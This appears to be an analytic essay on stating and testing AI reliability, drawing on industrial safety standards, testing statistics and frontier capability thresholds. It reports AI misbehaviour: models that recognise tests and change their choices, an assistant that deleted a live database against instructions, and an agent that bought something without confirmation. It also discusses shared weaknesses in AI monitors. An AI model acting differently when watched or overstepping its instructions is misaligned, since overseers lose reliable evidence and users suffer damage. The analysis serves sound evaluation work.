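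Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm vary widely with the difficulty of the test. Through the API, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.3% of single risky messages. When another Claude model played a user through a whole conversation, following a scripted persona and tactics, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of conversations, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. On claude.ai, the figures were 100% and 94%. Neither of the API failure rates, 0.7% and 40%, is the share of real users whom the model fails, because the single messages leave out the pressure of a long conversation and the scripts apply more pressure than most people would.

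Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this makes the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

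The missing estimate could change the ranking, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the same shares applied to the sandbox test and both models behaved perfectly whenever they suspected a test. All the violations would then come from the remaining scenarios, at a rate of 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5, which would reverse the ranking. The bias could also run the other way, since a model may break more rules when it thinks nothing real is at stake. In all four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access.

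## How safety-critical industries state failure rates

A chemical plant may have an emergency valve that closes when the pressure gets too high. Its engineers could say that the valve closes in 99.5% of emergencies, but they normally say that it fails on one demand in 200. From that figure they can work out how often to expect an accident:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

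Suppose a safety valve fails one in every 200 times it is needed. If the pressure gets too high once every two years, the valve will fail to stop it about once in 400 years. Engineers can also start from the accident rate they will tolerate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. If they can tolerate one accident in 10,000 years, and the pressure still gets too high once every two years, the valve may fail no more than one in every 5,000 times it is needed.

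A valve with a 99.5% success rate would allow 25 times as many accidents as one with a 99.98% success rate, though the two rates look similar. Other industries count failures per hour or per mile, depending on what exposes people to danger, and they often set stricter limits for failures with worse consequences.

### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Industries such as railways and oil refining have their own versions. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and level 4 is the strictest.

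How engineers state the failure rate of a safety function depends on how often it has to act. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a low-demand function acts no more than once a year, and engineers state its average probability of failure on demand. They state the number of dangerous failures per hour for a function that acts more often or runs continuously. An emergency valve usually has a low-demand function. A controller that keeps a chemical reaction stable runs continuously and can cause an accident as soon as it fails.

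The table combines the per-demand ranges in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) with the per-hour ranges in IEC (2003), the process-industry version of the standard. The other two columns are converted from these ranges.

| Level | Failures per demand | Success rate | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
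| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Each level adds one nine of reliability. The two measures roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year. If such a function fails on one demand in 100, it causes an accident about once in 100 years, which is close to the boundary between levels 1 and 2 in the last column.

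Papers on AI sometimes misstate the requirement for level 4. Rabanser and colleagues write that it requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, without saying whether this is per demand or per hour. The upper limit for level 4 is 10⁻⁴ per demand, ten times the figure they give. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour is the upper limit for level 1, the weakest level.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets 10⁻⁵ per demand as the lowest failure probability that anyone may claim for a single system. It explains that this limit, and the corresponding one of 10⁻⁹ per hour, represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. HSE, a regulator, mistakenly gives the per-demand limit as 10⁻⁶.

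### How engineers calculate the probability of failure

Engineers don't wait for thousands of emergencies to find out how often a valve fails. They calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts. A valve that has stuck open gives no sign of it until somebody tests it or an emergency happens. If a fault can appear at any moment between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average, so

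average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults per hour and T is the number of hours between tests. In the 61508 Association's example, λ is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve and its controls, and the plant tests them once a year. The probability of failure is then about 0.9%, just inside level 2.

Suppose the plant adds a second valve, and either one can stop the flow. If the valves failed independently, the probability that both were stuck would be about (λT)² / 3, or 0.011%, 80 times lower than with one valve. But the Association assumes that 10% of faults affect both valves at once, as a bad batch of parts might. That makes the probability 0.105%, only about nine times lower, and nearly all of it comes from the shared faults.

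The complete system in the example also has three pressure sensors and a controller. The Association first calculates that the system reduces the risk by a factor of 777. A more careful allowance for faults shared by the sensors lowers the factor to 717. Allowing for tests that miss some faults, including 15% of those in the valves, lowers it to 295. All three calculations are for the same equipment, and all three put the system in level 2 because each level covers a tenfold range.

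This method works for what IEC calls random hardware failures, which result from wear and other physical deterioration, but not for systematic failures, which result from mistakes in design, software, manufacturing or operation. A systematic failure will happen again under the same conditions until somebody corrects the mistake, and IEC says such failures cannot be quantified statistically.

The standard deals with them by prescribing how engineers must design, check and maintain a system. An engineer who meets all its requirements may claim the target failure rate for the function, even though part of that rate rests on judgment. Software can therefore receive a level 3 rating without anyone having observed its failure rate, and the rating is mainly evidence of how carefully people developed the software.

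### Spurious trips

The integrity levels count only dangerous failures. If the valve closes when nothing is wrong, engineers call this a spurious trip, a nuisance failure or a safe failure. A spurious trip is the counterpart of a false alarm. IEC requires designers in the process industry to state the highest spurious trip rate they will accept. Unnecessary shutdowns cost money, and restarting a plant can be dangerous.

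Engineers often trade one kind of failure against the other by choosing how many sensors must agree. Suppose that each sensor has a 1% chance of being stuck on "normal" and a 1% chance of being stuck on "danger", and that sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trigger a shutdown | 0.01% | 1.99% |
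| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A company that puts several filters around an AI model faces the same choice. It could also copy the practice of stating false alarms as a rate over time. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, a programmer whose agent sends 2,000 harmless requests a day would be interrupted about twice a day, even though 0.1% sounds low.

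### Severity classes and the definition of risk

The IEC defines risk as the combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the two in their safety score and credit the classical formulation of risk to Kaplan and Garrick (1981).

Multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of deaths it would cause gives a single number, but very different dangers can have the same result. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths. Industries that worry more about the second can set a separate probability limit for each level of severity.

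The US Federal Aviation Administration classifies aircraft failures by severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. For large aircraft, the limits are about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure per 10 million and one catastrophic failure per billion. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 33 years to fly a billion hours.

AI benchmarks usually don't classify failures by severity. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. With severity classes, a developer could accept formatting mistakes in one task in 100 and still refuse to release an agent that deletes databases in one task in 100,000.

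### Time between failures and availability

The mean time between failures is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time is 1 divided by that rate. A part with a rate of one failure per million hours has a mean time between failures of 114 years, though it may wear out after ten years. The figure describes many parts during their normal working life, so a plant with 1,000 of them should expect a failure about every six weeks. At a constant failure rate, a part has only a 37% chance of running for the mean time without failing.

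Availability is the share of time that a system is able to work. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) notes that it depends on both failures and repairs:

availability = average running time / (average running time + average repair time)

If an AI company promises 99.9% availability, its service can be down for about 8.8 hours a year. The promise doesn't cover the accuracy of the answers, so a service that meets it could still get a tenth of questions wrong.

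99.9% availability and 99.9% accuracy can result in the same number of failures with very different effects. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, spread evenly. A 0.1% failure rate means 365,000 unanswered requests a year if the failures are all outages, or 365,000 wrong answers if the service is always available. Users notice an outage at once and can wait or go elsewhere, but they may act on a wrong answer because it looks like a correct one.

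For the emergency valve, availability and success on demand are nearly the same. It fails every demand that comes while it is stuck and no others, so a valve that is stuck 0.9% of the time fails about 0.9% of demands. A language model can be running normally and still fail on a particular question, so its failure rate depends on what people ask.

### Driverless cars

People already judge driverless cars, which are AI systems, by failures per mile. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report disengagements, which are exits from self-driving mode. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. The table restates the paper's rates per million miles.

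| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per million miles | Change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 83 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with Zoox's 98,000. As success rates, Waymo drove 99.99% of its miles without a disengagement and Zoox 99.94%, which makes the sevenfold difference in their disengagement rates hard to see.

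The trends are less certain than they appear in the table. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. In the review's analysis, which allows for this extra variance, Waymo's decline is indistinguishable from no change, while the declines at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear.

Disengagement rates are also a poor substitute for crash rates. A cautious safety driver who takes over early raises the rate, while a dangerous manoeuvre does not count if nobody takes over. A company can also lower its rate by choosing easier roads. Crashes per million miles, broken down by severity and compared with the rates for human drivers on similar roads, would be a much better measure of safety. But serious crashes are rare, so estimating their rate takes far more miles.

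### How far the conventions fit language models

In 2003, the IEC did not allow AI in general-purpose programmable controllers if a plant relied on their past record to justify using them for level 2 functions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues, more optimistically, that established statistical methods can work for AI agents if developers define failures in advance and record exposure, measured for example in hours of work or calls to software tools. They rarely record exposure now, so a list of AI incidents can show what goes wrong but not how often.

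The choice of unit makes a large difference. Suppose a filter stops 99.5% of harmful requests. That resembles level 2, but the per-demand ranges are for functions that act at most once a year. If the filter faces 1,000 harmful requests a day, five get through each day, or about 0.2 an hour, which is about 20,000 times the limit for level 1. This comparison is harsh because most requests that get through will not lead to serious harm. For a fair comparison, the developer would need to know what share do.

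A failure rate, like a benchmark score, also depends on the mix of tasks, and language models have no fixed range of inputs. If a model fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of unusual ones, its overall failure rate rises from 0.15% to 0.59% when new users raise the share of unusual requests from 1% to 10%. The review therefore recommends stating the intended users and the kinds of input covered with every reliability claim.

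Most failures of a language model are systematic in IEC's sense, because they come from its training and design, not from wear. Developers can still estimate how often the model fails in real use by sampling requests from that use, much as a pollster can estimate opinions that are not random. The estimate won't apply to a different mix of requests.

Developers often have one AI model check another's work. If each model independently misses 1% of dangerous actions, only 0.01% will get past both. But if half of those misses come from a weakness that both models share, about 0.5% will get past both, so the second model only halves the risk. The review cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Under IEC (1997), a draft of the standard, engineers could treat safety systems as independent only if they used totally different approaches and different types of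 equipment, and shared no parts whose failure could disable them all, so two copies of one model would not qualify.

A human reviewer is more independent of the model, but not very reliable. HSE says that engineers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten, even in a well-designed system, and on one in 100 at best. Somebody who approves hundreds of routine actions by an AI agent each day could easily do worse. Similarly, IEC requires engineers to assume that a control system reduces risk by a factor of less than ten unless they build it to the safety standards. The same assumption would be a sensible default for an AI monitor when its developers have little evidence of how well it works.

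According to the review, evidence expires when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change, and developers should retest whatever the change affects. IEC accepts long operating experience with the same components as part of the evidence for some level 4 functions. A company that replaces its model every few months can't build up years of experience with one version, though a popular model may handle more requests in a week than an emergency valve does in its lifetime. A new version may also fail on requests that the old one handled well, so a lower average failure rate doesn't show that every use has become safer.

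These conventions work least well for deliberate attacks. IEC tells engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but it leaves detailed security requirements to other standards. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their reliability measures. A stuck valve does not cause the pressure in a chemical plant to rise, so engineers can multiply the chance of a demand on the valve by the chance that it fails. But an attacker looks for the inputs on which a model fails and then uses them repeatedly. A model that fails on one in 100,000 ordinary requests may fail on nearly every request from someone who has found such an input, and that person can tell others how to do the same.

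## How much testing a claimed error rate needs

Suppose a developer runs a system 300 times and it never fails. If the true error rate is ε and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. The highest error rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives, for small ε,

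ε ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 error-free trials support a claim of 99% success. Each additional nine takes ten times as many trials, so 99.9% takes about 3,000 and 99.999% takes about 300,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

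A perfect score on a short test supports only a modest claim. Fifty successes in fifty attempts are compatible with a true error rate of 6%. The 0% hijacking rate that Claude Opus 5 recorded over 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true rate of 2.3%.

The 95% means that a system that fails more often than the bound would get through the test without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's error rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

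The required number of trials grows when failures occur:

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed to show 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 17,000 |

Evaluators should choose a row before they start, because someone who keeps adding trials until the system passes will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time. A longer test is more likely to pass a good system. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, but a 76% chance of failing at most ten times in 17,000.

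### Comparing two systems

Showing that one model fails half as often as another takes even more testing. An evaluator needs about 2,300 independent trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 0.2% and 0.1% takes about 23,500 trials of each.

Most benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, and developers often run each task once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such scores vary by chance. They tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two kinds of agent software and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.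 One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time, did not remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word, and later steps build on that word. In one example, two runs of the same model began with 93 identical tokens. One run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it.

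The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. If it is σ, the number of complete runs that each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of Δ points is about

15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes 36 runs per agent to detect a one-point gain, nine to detect a two-point gain, and two to detect a five-point gain. A two-point gain based on one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of progress.

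These figures cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. The agent that averaged 31.4% had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of similar work, the success rate from a single run would have a standard error of 2.1 points as an estimate of success on that work, and averaging unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 1.8. In a simulated example from Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks run 20 times each, the correct standard error is 7.3 points, but an evaluator who counted all 400 runs as separate tasks would get 2.5.

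### Systems too reliable to test

The rule of three becomes impractical at the failure rates that some industries require. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

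Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

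Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who starts with good evidence that the program is reliable can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence. In one example, an observer who wants even odds that the program will last a million hours, but will test it for only 1,000, has to believe in the million hours almost from the start.

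Such a belief could rest on the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a record rarely justifies much confidence. If all n earlier products met the target and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). With ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, even if the new product is just like the old ones.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same kind of calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

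Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ, a tester needs to observe about (1.96 / δ)² failures, which is 96 deaths for 20% precision. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to observe that many, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

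*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven. Nobody would build a self-driving car without extensive precautions, so the post proposes asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have. This question is more realistic. But if the target is far beyond what the driving can show, the case for safety depends mainly on the precautions, and the post warns that people still claim great safety from far too little evidence.

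AI developers can test faster than car makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each much faster than in real use. Butler and Finelli allowed for this kind of speed-up. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they could check even the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years. But testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it. If a person needs five minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers would take about 14 years of full-time work.

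### Learning more from limited tests

Evaluators can reduce the number of trials if they know something about where failures occur. In importance sampling, they test failure-prone inputs more often than users would send them, and then correct for having done so. If an input x has probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the test, each failure on it counts as P(x) / Q(x) of a failure:

estimated error rate = (1 / n) × Σ P(x) / Q(x), summed over the failed trials

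For example, a model might fail 10% of the time on a kind of question that makes up 0.1% of real use, and never fail on anything else. Its error rate is 0.01%, so 10,000 ordinary trials would produce about one failure. If half of the 10,000 trials use the difficult kind of question, the model fails about 500 of them. Each failure is then given a weight of 0.002, which is the question's share of real use divided by its share of the test (0.001 / 0.5). The estimate is still 0.01%, but it is far more precise.

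*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to school mathematics. It used nine question templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. The models answered each question several times, and the most common answer was taken. Failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from questions containing the fraction 2/7. The paper's algorithm ran for ten rounds, each time shifting the test towards values that had appeared in failures. The final mix still included some ordinary questions.

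| Model | Error rate on one template, with a vote of 16 answers | Number of nines |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 0.025% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.033% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.061% | 3.2 |

All three models succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. Importance sampling usually cut the number of trials needed by a factor of between 1 and 17. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini on another template with a vote of 16 answers, but it almost disappeared with a vote of four. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves repeated ones, which are easier to target, so importance sampling would probably help less with a model that answers only once.

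None of the rates in the table reaches the five nines in the paper's title. For some other combinations of model and template, Kim and colleagues found no failures in a million samples, with a 99% confidence interval of zero to 0.00053%, which meets the five-nines standard. However, they drew the samples from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question. A million such samples contain less information than a million fresh runs, so the interval is probably too narrow.

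Importance sampling saves effort only if failures cluster on a few recognisable inputs and the search finds the main clusters. If it misses one, the ordinary questions in the mix may contain no failures from that cluster, in which case the estimate will be too low but look precise. There is some evidence of clustering outside mathematics. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for education in Vietnam, 115 of 142 failures in a 500-task run resembled at least one later failure. But these matches were based on descriptions of what went wrong, which evaluators don't have when they choose the inputs.

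Evaluators can also extrapolate from the most failure-prone inputs they have found. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability p that each query produces a harmful response, even for queries whose sampled responses were all harmless. In its data, −ln p for the worst query, the one with the highest p, tended to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grew tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a p of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce a harmful response about 2% of the time. The researchers fitted this trend to the ten most failure-prone queries in each test.

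The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very wrong. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any useful instructions.

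The forecasts assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would make the first assumption false. They checked the trend only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but popular models receive billions of queries.

A third approach is a hierarchical model, which uses results from one kind of task to improve the estimate for another. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, with ten runs per chemical. No model made a mistake on the two chemicals with a single hazard statement. On the seven with several, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70.

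None of the models failed on the single-statement chemicals, and the rule of three would give almost the same upper limit for each model's error rate. The hierarchical model assumes that an AI model's error rates on the two kinds of chemical come from a shared distribution, so failures on one kind raise the estimate for the other. Across the range of starting assumptions the researchers tried, the highest average estimate for the single-statement chemicals was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini, 11.5% for Gemini and 13.7% for Qwen.

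Borrowing information between two kinds of task is reasonable if they need similar skills. If they don't, good results on one kind will make the model look too safe on the other. Borrowing information also doesn't make repeated runs on one chemical equivalent to tests of different chemicals. Tunctürk and colleagues say that their 267 usable runs could be worth as few as nine independent trials. When they counted every run as independent, their estimates of GPT-5-mini's overall error rate ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%. When they counted chemicals instead, the range was 0.4% to 33.5%.

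### What breaks the calculation

All of these calculations assume that the grader is right. If a grader misses a share m of real failures and wrongly fails a share w of correct answers, then

measured error rate = ε(1 − m) + (1 − ε)w

If a model's true error rate is 0.1%, an AI grader that misses 10% of failures and wrongly fails 0.5% of correct answers would report an error rate of 0.59%. About 85% of the reported failures would be the grader's mistakes. People can correct these by rechecking the reported failures, since there are few of them. Failures that the grader missed are harder to find because they are among thousands of passes. After a test of n trials with no reported failures, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3 / (n(1 − m)), where m is the share of failures the grader misses. If the grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no reported failures give an upper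 bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Evaluators can estimate m by giving the grader answers they know to be wrong, but the estimate will be too low if those errors are easier to spot than the model's real mistakes.

Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues avoided most of them by generating their questions from templates, but a question's wording can also cause failures. In one template, a person mixes sugar and water, and the question adds the teaspoons of sugar and the cups of water into a single total. Qwen often converted the cups into teaspoons when the recipe used one cup, and such questions caused 86% of its failures on that template. Kim and colleagues attribute these failures to the model, but the question is odd too. Leaving them out would cut the measured error rate on that template to about a seventh of its value.

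The trials must also be independent. An evaluator who runs 300 questions ten times each has 3,000 trials, and if none fails, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.1%. But if the model always gets the same result on the same question, nine of the ten runs on each question add no information, and the bound is 1%.

The test also has to resemble real use. If a type of request makes up 1% of real use but is missing from the test, a model could fail every such request and still pass all 3,000 trials. Its true error rate would then be at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound. More trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knew how to use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

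A model that recognises tests creates a similar problem. Suppose it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested in 43% of 3,000 clean trials, the share in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. If the evaluator discarded those trials, 1,710 would remain, and the upper bound on the error rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.18%. Even 0.18% could be too low, since a model might recognise a test without showing any sign of it. Sampling real conversations avoids the problem, but developers can do this only once people are using the model.

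## Which measure fits capability thresholds and deployment decisions

An error rate helps with a decision only when someone compares it with a limit. Developers and regulators have to decide separately whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous and whether it is reliable enough to use. A model that breaks into a computer in 2% of attempts is useless to a security company that needs it to succeed every time, but dangerous when used by a criminal who can keep trying.

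### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with such thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers who sign it to define their own thresholds. The companies often revise their frameworks, and the table describes the 2025 versions.

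| Framework | What the threshold describes | Repeated attempts | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training; full automation of a junior researcher's work | No number given | Stronger safeguards if the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical threats; automated attacks on reasonably well-defended computers | No number given | Company leaders weigh all the evidence and may act as a precaution |
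| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Enough help to attackers to add severe expected harm | No number given | Alert thresholds that warn before a model reaches the critical level |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers, which each developer defines | No number given, but testers should draw out as much ability as likely misusers could | A safety margin |

These thresholds, such as "significant help", don't specify success rates, so each company has to choose tests and scores to stand in for them, and that choice can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. In several 2025 system cards, for example, OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a challenge would solve it by this standard 72% of the time.

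Anthropic and OpenAI have treated doubt as a reason for caution. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later.

Ruling out an ability takes a lot of testing if attackers can retry. Suppose a model fails a task in every one of n independent attempts, and the evaluator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with k attempts has less than a 10% chance of success. The evaluator then needs

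n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28k

so an attacker with 100 attempts calls for about 2,800 failed attempts in the test. By the rule of three, an evaluator who stops at 100 has ruled out only success rates above about 3%.

### Whether repeated attempts should count

The case for setting thresholds by pass@k is that attackers can retry, which a single-attempt score doesn't measure. Pass@k also gives an earlier warning. A model that succeeds on only 0.7% of attempts has a single-attempt score that looks like zero, but its pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, is about 50%. Cost per success has the further advantage that a regulator can compare it with a cost outside AI, such as a human hacker's fee. Once the model is cheaper than the human, more people can afford the attack.

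One objection is that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any task with a success rate above zero, so the choice of k largely determines the result. A regulator could set k from the budget of a plausible attacker, but nobody knows that budget well. Cost per success also falls whenever computing gets cheaper, so an unchanged model could cross the threshold a year after its release. That would be awkward for the developer, though the danger would have grown. If the model's weights had been published, it would be too late to withdraw it.

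The more serious objection is that many attackers can't tell which attempt worked. If an attack has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time, the chance of getting all five right in one run is 3%. If the attacker can check each step and try it up to ten times, the chance rises to 99.5%. Someone breaking into a computer often can check, because a step either gives access or doesn't. A novice following instructions for a biological weapon may need weeks of laboratory work to find out that one step was wrong, and each failure uses up materials and risks discovery.

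Pass@k or cost per success seems the better basis for hacking thresholds, provided the developer states k and the budget. For biological weapons, the accuracy of a single set of instructions matters more, although an attacker with expert help could make more use of retries. In both cases, the developer could publish the success rate on each task and the cost per attempt so that others could calculate the result for a different attacker.

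### Limiting capability by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit that doesn't depend on tasks. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence can surpass people. They want developers to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

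Perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, measures how well the model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average loss itself. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Developers then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, to solve problems and act as an assistant.

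overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

These small differences per token multiply over a passage. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the mathematics model. The second model would therefore give a typical 100-token passage a probability about 10 billion times higher. Neither the per-token probability nor the passage-level ratio indicates what the model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear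 at which point on the scale.

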